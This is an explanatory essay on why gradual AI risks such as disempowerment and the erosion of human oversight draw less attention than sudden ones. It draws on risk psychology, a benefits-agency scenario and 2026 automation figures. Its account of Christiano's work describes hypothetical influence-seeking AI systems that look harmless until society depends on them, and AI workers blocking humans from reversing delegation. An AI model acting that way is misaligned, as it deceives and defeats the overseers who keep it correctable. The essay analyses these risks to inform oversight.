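# Why slow AI risks without memorable incidents may be neglected

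## What the neglect claim says and where it came from

Much of the writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) describes sudden risks, where the harm would come in one identifiable event. For example, someone might use a model to design a pathogen and release it, or an AI system might seize control from the people who run it. Other risks are undramatic, meaning that the harm would build up in small steps with no single event to mark it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. If a state comes to live on taxes from AI profits instead of its citizens' labour, it has little reason to go on representing those citizens. They could lose their representation without a coup.

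The neglect claim is that undramatic risks get too little attention because people judge danger by the examples they can recall or imagine. Its proponents usually apply it to three processes. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation, without any AI seizing power. In the erosion of oversight, people keep checking AI, but their checks no longer catch or change anything. Epistemic degradation is a slow decline in people's skills, sources or shared standards for finding out what is true.

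The line between sudden and undramatic risks is not sharp. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no "single defining event", yet its definition also says that small disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. An undramatic risk can therefore end dramatically, but it lacks a striking event early on, while people could still change course.

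### Availability and vividness

People often judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, explains it with a question from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter. More have it third, but most people guess the opposite because "rope" comes to mind faster than "park". The shortcut often works because common things tend to be easy to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency determines what people remember, such as how newspapers choose their stories.

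An exemplar is the case, real or fictional, that comes to mind when someone names a risk. For a pandemic it might be Covid-19, and for an AI takeover it might be the *Terminator* films. Most people would struggle to think of one for epistemic degradation.

Vividness, a separate property, is how concrete, emotionally striking and easy to picture a piece of information is. It can sway judgement even when nobody is recalling a past case. Yudkowsky cites a study of business students about to travel to Bangkok. On average, one group would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, a second $13.90 for the flights both ways, and a third $7.44 for the entire trip. The group offered the widest cover would pay the least, presumably because an attack on one flight is easier to picture than an attack at some point on a trip.

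### The argument in five steps

Laid out in full, the neglect claim is a chain:

1. Undramatic risks produce no incidents, meaning discrete, dated events of harm or near harm that someone can report and count.
2. People judge the size of a risk by the exemplars that come to mind.
3. People therefore judge undramatic risks to be smaller than they are.
4. Attention and effort follow that judgement.
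5. The real size of undramatic risks warrants more attention and effort than they get.

Steps 1 and 2 imply only that people will judge an undramatic risk to be smaller than a sudden risk of the same size, which is not quite enough to establish step 3. If people generally overestimate AI dangers, their estimate of the undramatic ones could be about right.

"Neglect" can also mean that people judge a risk too small, that they give it little attention, or that they put too little money, staff and research into it. These don't always occur together. An official can think the erosion of oversight is serious but never raise it because they have no remedy to propose. A foundation can fund years of work on a problem that no newspaper covers. Only the claim about attention can be checked without first settling how large the risk is, because "too small" and "too little" are judgments relative to the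 risk's actual size.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts picked the three of 24 AI risks that worried them most over five years. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for rated severity. This risk looks fairly undramatic, so the neglect claim would lead one to expect the reverse, a lower rank for concern than for severity. The comparison is rough because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top concerns from the full list.

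Each step needs its own kind of evidence. For step 1, researchers can compare the risks that people foresee with the harms that incident databases record. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) finds that overreliance and loss of human agency make up 7% of the risks researchers describe, 0.6% of the risks developers list for their own models, and 2% of recorded harms. The gap between 7% and 2% fits step 1, but the databases do record some of these harms, and a low count might also mean that the harm is rare. To tell whether the harm is rare or just rarely recorded, someone would have to track it with an indicator that doesn't rely on incident reports. An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly to show whether a slow change is under way.

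Researchers can test step 2 experimentally by giving two groups the same facts about a risk, adding a memorable case for only one group, and comparing their estimates. Step 3 is much harder to test. Researchers can check guesses about causes of death against mortality tables, but no such table exists for disempowerment. They can only compare one judgement with another, such as the public's with specialists', or one person's before and after studying the arguments closely.

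Testing step 4 requires comparing records of spending, staffing and publication with what people believed at the time. A common variant of the step is that talk of sudden catastrophe crowds out everything else. There is some evidence against this variant. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a research news release, reports a 2025 study in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who encountered apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed alert to its present harms. However, present harms are a different category from undramatic risks, because many present harms involve plenty of incidents.

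Psychology cannot establish step 5, because a bias in the people judging a risk does not change the size of the risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual AI scenarios, calls their forecasts "rather unlikely" because of gaps in how they describe society. If that is right, low attention may be a sound response to a small risk, even if steps 1 and 2 are true. Yudkowsky warns that people who learn about biases and then look for them only in their opponents reason worse than before. His warning applies to anyone who makes the neglect claim.

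### From good stories to boring apocalypses

The idea is older than the current worry about AI and has changed considerably over time. The first part came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) surveyed the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential. Bostrom reasoned that if films and novels shape people's sense of which scenarios are realistic, people would overrate the ones that make a good story. He called this "good-story bias" and suggested correcting for it by giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

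His boring scenario, though, is humankind "suddenly going extinct", with no warning and no successor. It is boring because it has no plot rather than because it is slow. Slow decline appears elsewhere in the essay, among what Bostrom calls "whimpers". One of these is an evolutionary process that wears away human values over a long period. He took it seriously because choices made soon might start a process that nobody could later stop, but his passage on good-story bias does not mention it.

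Bostrom was also more careful about the evidence than some of his successors. He presents the argument as a hypothetical, opening it with "Suppose". He describes the data on how people estimate risks as "ambiguous", citing one study in which the public's estimates look broadly rational, and he doubts that findings about personal risks would apply easily to the survival of the species.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, applied the availability heuristic to extinction risk. The 2008 version of his chapter repeats the geographer Robert Kates's observation that people who live on flood plains seem to worry about losses no greater than those from floods they have recently experienced. Yudkowsky generalises that experience of small hazards does not prepare people for large ones, and that they may underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened.

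This complicates the neglect claim, because an AI takeover has never happened either. If people drew only on real cases, they would underrate sudden and undramatic AI risks alike, so the difference has to come from fiction. Yudkowsky noticed that journalists who mention *Terminator* treat the film as something that happened once and might well happen again, and he called this error "generalization from fictional evidence". Films therefore give people examples of a takeover to recall. It is unclear whether these examples make people take the risk more seriously, because people can also laugh off a scenario for resembling a film.

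Ten years later three scholars working from law and policy turned the complaint on the researchers themselves. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argued that the study of existential risk concentrated on single causes with a direct path to extinction, and so overlooked slower and more tangled routes to the same end. They borrowed a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

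The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability means the weaknesses in human systems that make people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake is a hazard, but it threatens a town only if the town stands in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions cannot withstand the shock. Risk is the product of the three terms, so halving vulnerability lowers it as much as halving the hazard does. The formula is useful for showing how many places there are to intervene, but nobody should put real numbers into it, as Nathaniel Cooke points out in a guide to disaster research for the Effective Altruism Forum.

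Liu and colleagues use AI as one of their worked examples. Research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, had centred on keeping such a system's goals in line with humanity's. They thought this work necessary, but also worried that unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computational propaganda might together create so much distrust that states could no longer cooperate against any large danger, whether or not AI caused it. They attribute the gap in research to how a field defines its subject, not to the availability heuristic. If only discrete events with quick and direct effects qualify as existential risks, slow routes to catastrophe are excluded before anyone has judged how large those risks are. They also feared that a neat technical fix would give politicians an excuse to do nothing more.

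### Kuhlemann's "sexy" and "unsexy" risks

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who was then a doctoral candidate at University College London, gave the contrast its catchiest names. Kuhlemann (2019), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, divides catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. Cooke summarises her criteria, three for each side:

| | "Sexy" risks | "Unsexy" risks |
|---|---|---|
| State of knowledge | Neat, with a clear disciplinary home, as asteroids have in astronomy | Messy, spread over many disciplines, with no existing institution to take charge |
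| Onset | Sudden, within hours or perhaps a few years | Gradual, as hidden damage to shared goods accumulates |
| Drivers | Technology, as the cause, the cure or both | Human behaviour and attitudes, which may need radical social change |

Hostile AI takeover is one of the standard "sexy" cases. In a 2018 talk, Kuhlemann argued that such risks get more resources and air time, while people neglect the others, play them down or relabel them as something else. Her complaint is more about attention and effort than about how large people judge the risks to be. Häggström and Rhodes (2019) introduced her article in *Guest editorial* with the worry that the drama of science-fiction-like scenarios risks "hijacking our attention" from emergencies already in progress.

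Her explanation goes beyond availability to include complexity, cognitive biases and a failure of imagination that she attributes to hubris. The "creeping normalcy" of her title is what other writers call a shifting baseline. People compare the present only with the recent past, so a long trend looks normal at every point. This would hide a slow change even from someone who remembers examples very well.

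Undramatic AI risks fit Kuhlemann's typology only in part. They are gradual, messy and largely driven by behaviour, but they also plainly involve technology, which is a feature of her "sexy" risks. Her leading case is instead human overpopulation, which she calls the most unsexy and pervasive global catastrophic risk. According to Cooke, the vast majority of scholars in the field do not take that case seriously.

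One can drop overpopulation and keep the typology, because the criteria describe how a risk presents itself, not how large it is. For the same reason, classifying a risk as "unsexy" is not evidence that people underrate it. People may ignore overpopulation because it develops slowly, or because they have examined the case for concern and found it weak. Either explanation could also apply to any slow AI risk that people ignore.

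### The claim reaches AI

Slow AI risks got their own literature soon afterwards. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasted the usual picture of a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which many lesser harms compound over time. A year later, Kulveit and colleagues criticized how effort had been divided, writing that misuse and abrupt takeover had motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. The body of their paper argues from mechanisms in the economy, culture and the state, and the argument doesn't depend on explaining why other people missed the risk.

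Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) again emphasize psychology in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They use "trajectory neglect" to mean underestimating harms that depend on a history of use when safety work prioritizes vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They do not rank slow harms above existential threats or treat every change in a user as damage, and they note that some studies find that AI companions temporarily reduce loneliness.

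Li and colleagues give three reasons why slow harms are hard to see: salience, attribution and measurement. Only salience has to do with what comes to mind. Attribution and measurement would be difficult even for an observer with no biases. If a user grows more isolated while talking to an assistant every day, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, or the user may have turned to the assistant because of it. Finding out which requires repeated observation and a suitable comparison group, not a better memory for examples.

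## How people could lose influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment has been argued for in more detail than the other undramatic risks, mostly by Kulveit and colleagues. They start by asking why institutions serve people at all. Governments, markets and media do so imperfectly, but well enough that most people in rich countries can buy coffee, send their children to school and find something they like to read.

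Kulveit and colleagues argue that people control institutions in two ways. Explicit control is what people do on purpose, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit control comes from an institution's need for people. For example, an army needs soldiers who will obey, so a government has to avoid orders that too many of them would refuse. Nobody has to plan implicit control or even notice it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it matters more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

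AI would weaken implicit control directly, by doing the work that institutions need people for. This would in turn weaken explicit control. For example, people could still have the legal right to strike after AI had replaced most workers, but a strike would not put pressure on an employer that didn't need their work.

Competition would drive the change. A firm whose managers check every decision loses business to a firm that lets AI decide in seconds. Governments face similar pressure because they compete with one another over defence and economic growth. Each decision to hand over work can be sensible for the person who makes it.

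### Economy, state and culture

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of GDP at around 60%. People therefore influence the economy through both their work and their spending, which their wages pay for. If AI does most of the work, they could lose both kinds of influence.

People who lose influence might not become poor. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, they live well on dividends or government payments while directing a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them. It could be hard to tell early on which of these was happening. In the paper's simplified model, wages climb while automation spreads, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks, so rising pay would not prove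 that workers were safe.

People could also lose influence before AI is able to do their work. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they stop investing in training for it, and the shortage of skilled people becomes another reason to automate.

According to the argument about the state, governments that rely on taxing their citizens' earnings have a reason to educate them and keep them productive. "Rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, have less reason to, and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army instead. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use by the token (the small unit of text that a model processes), claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the government has long spent oil money on jobs, housing and cheap fuel for its citizens. Saudi Arabia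 is better evidence for relative disempowerment, since its citizens live fairly well but have little say in government.

Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may survive when the state depends less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that needs them for none of these. A government that wants to crush a protest today must find police willing to do it, and autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, the law might grow too complex for citizens to use without AI help.

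Culture has a similar hidden safeguard. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such a belief going. The paper's example of a cultural pattern that machines help to spread is harmless. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, slipped into the persona after a few lines of prompting.

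Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can each influence the others, so they may not keep each other in check. Governments regulate firms and public opinion can bring down governments, but tobacco companies also spent decades using their profits to shape policy and public attitudes. A well-meant remedy can solve a problem in one of these areas by creating one in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on its payments, so economic power shifts from them to the government. If the government also polices AI-made propaganda, it gains more power over what those citizens read.

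All of this assumes AI that can replace people almost everywhere. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests an earlier stage, in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well.

### Whether the slow process ends in a collapse

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes an accumulative risk that also builds up slowly, as lesser harms weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Many weaker AI systems could together cause this kind of catastrophe, while the paper's other type, a decisive catastrophe, typically needs one extremely powerful AI.

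She sets her "perfect storm" scenario in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated material has made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and hackers break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash during the blackouts and people riot, having stopped trusting official information years earlier. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack, so the years of weakening caused the collapse as much as the attack did.

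Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is different because it is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global economic problem. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread everywhere, but it is weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since most economies recovered.

Her scenario fits the neglect claim awkwardly because it is full of incidents. People would report the hacks, frauds and attacks on infrastructure, and journalists would cover them, but people would not see their combined effect. An incident database could hold thousands of entries without showing that society had become fragile.

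Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier described both kinds of ending in *What failure looks like* (2019). The gradual one starts from the fact that machine learning is good at hitting targets that people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. At first people notice when hitting a target no longer serves its purpose, and they fix the target. As the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to do the fixing too, and that AI pursues measurable targets of its own. Meanwhile people do get richer for a while, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and writes that "there may not be any discrete point" at which everyone recognises the failure.

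His other ending, "going out with a bang", adds the assumption that training produces some AI systems that seek influence. Such systems would make themselves useful and look harmless for as long as doing so gained them influence. Once society depended on so much automation that it could not recover from a widespread failure, a war or natural disaster might trigger one. He also allows for a takeover with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

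Kasirzadeh's definition includes a collapse, while Christiano treats it as one possible ending. Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't require one. They think disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction, but people might also live on, even comfortably, in a world they no longer control. The accounts also differ on the original cause. Christiano's whimper starts with the gap between what people can measure and what they want, which could open up even in an economy that still employed everyone. Kulveit and colleagues instead blame the loss of the need for people, which would be dangerous even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

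The slow process may never give people a memorable example unless it ends in a collapse, and by then it will be too late to use it. Christiano adds that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would serve as a warning. Competent management of AI could therefore make its larger risks harder to imagine.

### Ten years in a benefits agency

An agency with 400 caseworkers who decide disability benefit claims might buy an AI system that performs well by every measure the agency keeps. This example assumes good performance because a bad system would produce incidents. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, used averaged income data to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients, and it ended in a royal commission.

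For the first three years, the AI system only summarises each claimant's medical file and drafts the decision letter. A caseworker reads both and signs the letter. Waiting times fall from fourteen weeks to five. Caseworkers catch and correct some mistakes, as they always did with each other's drafts. But the summary now determines which facts a caseworker considers. She would have to read the whole file to notice an omission, and the agency bought the system so that she wouldn't have to. She sees nothing to report, and the claimant sees no problem either, because the letter is clear and has a human signature.

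In year four the system starts to recommend decisions. Caseworkers agree with it in 97 cases out of 100, so the agency lets it settle the clear cases alone, keeps some staff for appeals and stops replacing caseworkers who leave. When the system wrongly refuses someone, that person can appeal and win, and the agency corrects the decision and records a single error. Auditors find fewer errors than before. The union objects to the shrinking workforce, and newspapers cover the objection as a labour dispute.

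By now the agency has lost most of its implicit control. Caseworkers used to be able to resist a minister's harsh rule by giving claimants the benefit of the doubt, working slowly or calling a journalist. The AI system applies a new rule the afternoon it is introduced. Nobody reports the missing resistance, because nobody can point to a caseworker who would have resisted.

From year eight the system also designs the rules. The ministry wants to cut spending by 3% with as few complaints as possible. The system tests thousands of variants and proposes three, the minister picks one, and parliament passes it. The variants that draw the fewest complaints may be those that take money from people too ill or isolated to complain, which is Christiano's problem with measurable targets. An official might suspect this, but the colleagues who could have worked out an alternative have retired, and she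 would be objecting to a lawful decision by an elected government. A court would have no breach of law to rule on. By year ten the agency no longer understands its own rules, but no one could name the day this became true.

Other writers describe the same pattern on a larger scale. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as the accumulated result of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario around 2049 in which elections still take place and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. In this scenario, officials rush emergency relief to whichever sector is visibly collapsing, while the slower loss of people's economic role continues unchecked.

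A court might require humans to make the agency's decisions, or a party might win an election by promising to bring back the caseworkers. Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios tend to leave out this sort of resistance. Even in year ten, the minister could order the agency to take the work back. The agency would have to train hundreds of people while claims piled up, which would be expensive but possible.

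Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to this, but Christiano explained how it could in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He argued that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have nothing else to fall back on, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the change.

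### What the 2026 figures measure

Two trends in 2026 look like early signs of such a process. One is the falling share of US income that goes to workers. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics put this share at 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that another measure of the share has dropped below half for the first time in records going back to 1929. The two measures use different definitions, so the gap between them does not show a further decline.

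The decline began well before current AI systems. The Bureau's figure was 63.9% in early 2000, more than twenty years before ordinary people used chatbots. AI may have sped up the fall since then, but we can't tell by how much from the total. The money is also still going to people. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* reports that more of the economy's gains are flowing to corporations and investors. Employees can lose a good deal of influence this way, but other people gain it, whereas gradual disempowerment means that people as a whole lose influence.

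Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes. Income figures alone may not show important changes in control. For example, a benefits agency could hand the design of its rules to AI with almost no effect on labour's share of income, because only a handful of employees did that job.

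The other trend is AI's growing role in AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, adds that Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

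*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. So the ratings come from the same family of models whose contribution they measure. The jump from under 1% to 26% is large enough that some of it is surely real, but the exact figure is less reliable.

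METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Even a precise estimate of speed would not show how much control people kept, because a laboratory could double its pace while its staff made every important decision, or hand over those decisions without getting any faster.

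Disempowerment depends on whether people could still take the work back. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if AI developers coordinated on the pace of development. That suggests its managers believe people can still control the trend, at least collectively. A company that cut back alone would risk falling behind its rivals, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to drive the whole process of disempowerment.

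## How human oversight of AI can decay while it continues on paper

The caseworkers in the benefits agency went on signing letters long after their reviews had stopped changing decisions. Oversight can erode like this even when nobody is lazy or dishonest. AI may produce more than reviewers have time to read, or reviewers may come to trust a system that is usually right. An organisation can also get used to small departures from its own standards, and reviewers can lose the skill needed to spot a mistake.

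An organisation needs only a signature or a log entry to prove that a check took place, but proving that the check could have caught a problem is much harder.

### More work for the same reviewers

A reviewer with 400 minutes a day to check 200 items has two minutes for each. If AI increases the number of items tenfold and her employer hires no more reviewers, she has 12 seconds for each. She still opens every item and clicks "approve" or "reject", so the log still shows that she reviewed all of them.

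Suppose 2% of the items contain a serious error, and she catches three-quarters of those errors when she has two minutes per item but only a quarter when she has 12 seconds. These rates are invented to illustrate which numbers her manager would see.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items per day | 200 | 2,000 |
| Time per item | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Share logged as reviewed | 100% | 100% |
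| Items with an error | 4 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 3 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 1 | 30 |

The manager sees the first three rows and the number of errors caught, which has more than tripled, and might conclude that reviewing has improved. Nobody logs the errors the reviewer misses. Some will surface later as complaints, but a complaint about one item doesn't show that checking has got worse overall.

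The AI might also make fewer errors than people did. If only 0.5% of its items were wrong, she would miss seven or eight errors a day out of 2,000 items, slightly below the original rate of one in 200. Customers would be better off, but her review would remove only a quarter of the errors instead of three-quarters, so the good results would depend mostly on the AI. If an update made the AI worse, she would struggle to catch the extra errors.

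She could instead spend two minutes on each of 200 items chosen at random and leave the other 1,800 unreviewed. At the 2% error rate she would catch only about three errors a day, but within a few weeks she would have a fairly good idea of how often the AI goes wrong. She would log 10% of the items as reviewed. That figure would describe her work more accurately, but it looks worse to an auditor than 100%, and a rule that a human must review everything would forbid sampling.

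### Who checks AI-written code

Software companies face a version of this problem. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, describes human review as the next bottleneck now that AI has sped up the writing. This is partly reassuring because companies are still waiting for people to check the code. It would be more worrying if the backlog of unreviewed code disappeared without anyone hiring more reviewers or finding a better way to check.

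In the papers for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The company also disclosed that in the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

If colleagues spent an hour reviewing an engineer's daily code in 2024 and still spent an hour today, the amount of code that used to get the full hour would get 80 seconds. Engineers who no longer write code line by line have more time for reviewing, but even eight hours a day would allow less than 11 minutes for that amount. The real loss of attention may be smaller, because AI can use more lines than a person would for the same job, and automated tests find many faults without anyone reading the code.

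Blake (2026), in *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*, cites Google's report that AI generated 75% of its new production code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. The title's claim about security is misleading because it rests on a 2025 study by the security company Veracode, which did not test Google's code. In that study, AI-generated code passed security checks 55% of the time, which suggests that reviewers of AI code had plenty to find, at least with that year's models.

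Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research as a whole, and that people remained involved even where parts of the work were becoming automated. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI could still have written most of the code, since a person can decide what to build and have AI write it.

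Steering an AI's coding work is better evidence of human control than approving it, because someone who steers has to form a view of what the code should do. An engineer can approve a change after an hour's study or a glance, and the record looks the same either way. To find out whether oversight is eroding, a company would have to measure how often its reviewers catch real faults.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

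Reviewers who have enough time may still not check carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. It often starts from the sensible judgement that careful reading takes effort and, on most days, changes nothing. If an AI system is right 99 times out of 100, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right just as often.

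Better AI can lead to worse checking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who had a reason to stay alert.

Language models can mislead even people who know about the models' weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a course on using AI. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors with correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%.

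Automation bias may account for only part of that gap. The first group had good advice on all six cases, so the second group did worse partly because it had less help. A third group without any AI would have shown how much worse doctors did with bad advice than they would have done alone. The experiment was also too short to show trust build over months of correct answers, which is how automation bias would wear down oversight in an office or a hospital.

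Automation bias can persist for years without an incident because the reviewer's approvals are nearly always right. The caseworkers in the benefits agency agreed with their system in 97 cases out of 100. That agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the system was excellent or the caseworkers had stopped thinking about its recommendations.

### How departures become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a slower kind of decay in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the booster rockets on NASA's space shuttle. The designers assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They analysed the damage, decided the ring had enough safety margin, and kept flying. Some later flights caused worse damage, which engineers and managers compared with the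 damage they had already accepted. On 28 January 1986, after a freezing night, a joint failed. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people assumed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. NASA held formal reviews before each flight, where participants discussed the O-rings and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. These reviews were fully documented, even as the standard for acceptable damage shifted.

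The shuttle had flown 24 times before the disaster, which must have seemed like good evidence that it was safe. But a shuttle with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight would still complete 24 flights safely more than a third of the time (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). People who repeatedly take a small risk are likely to avoid harm for a while, and they tend to take this as proof that there was no risk.

An AI company might require two engineers to approve any change to the software that monitors its AI agents. In a busy week, one engineer approves a change alone, and nothing goes wrong. A few months later, most changes get only one approval, and someone updates the handbook to match. Every change now complies, and a new employee has no reason to think the rules were ever stricter. A missing second approval also leaves no physical evidence like the damaged O-rings that NASA's engineers could examine after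 shuttle flights.

Vaughan's example is an awkward fit for an undramatic risk, because it ended in one of the most famous accidents of the century. We know so much about the O-ring reviews because the disaster led to an official inquiry. Organisations that relax a rule without harm, sometimes because the rule was stricter than necessary, rarely get studied so closely. We can therefore learn from *Challenger* how a careful organisation can persuade itself to accept a danger, but not how often relaxing a rule leads to harm.

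### Losing the skill to check

Even a reviewer with enough time and a healthy distrust of AI has to be able to recognise its mistakes. People usually learn to do this by doing the work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away this practice but still leaves people to step in when the machine fails, which is often the hardest part of the job.

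Medicine has the most direct evidence. During a colonoscopy, the doctor, an endoscopist, looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors who were used to this help performed without it. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

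The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients, but nobody could say which ones. Many adenomas never become cancer, and those that do usually take years, so a doctor who missed one would have no incident to report. Researchers found the decline only by comparing the two rates.

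The study can't show that AI caused the decline. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients to AI at random, so the patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the two periods in ways the adjustment missed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, had also nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors might have missed more because they were overworked rather than because they had lost skill.

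Loss of skill is also hard to separate from automation bias. Two gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, cite research on this bias in a reply published in the same journal as the study. An endoscopist who is used to seeing a box appear around each polyp might search less actively when the AI is off, without having forgotten how. This would be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill.

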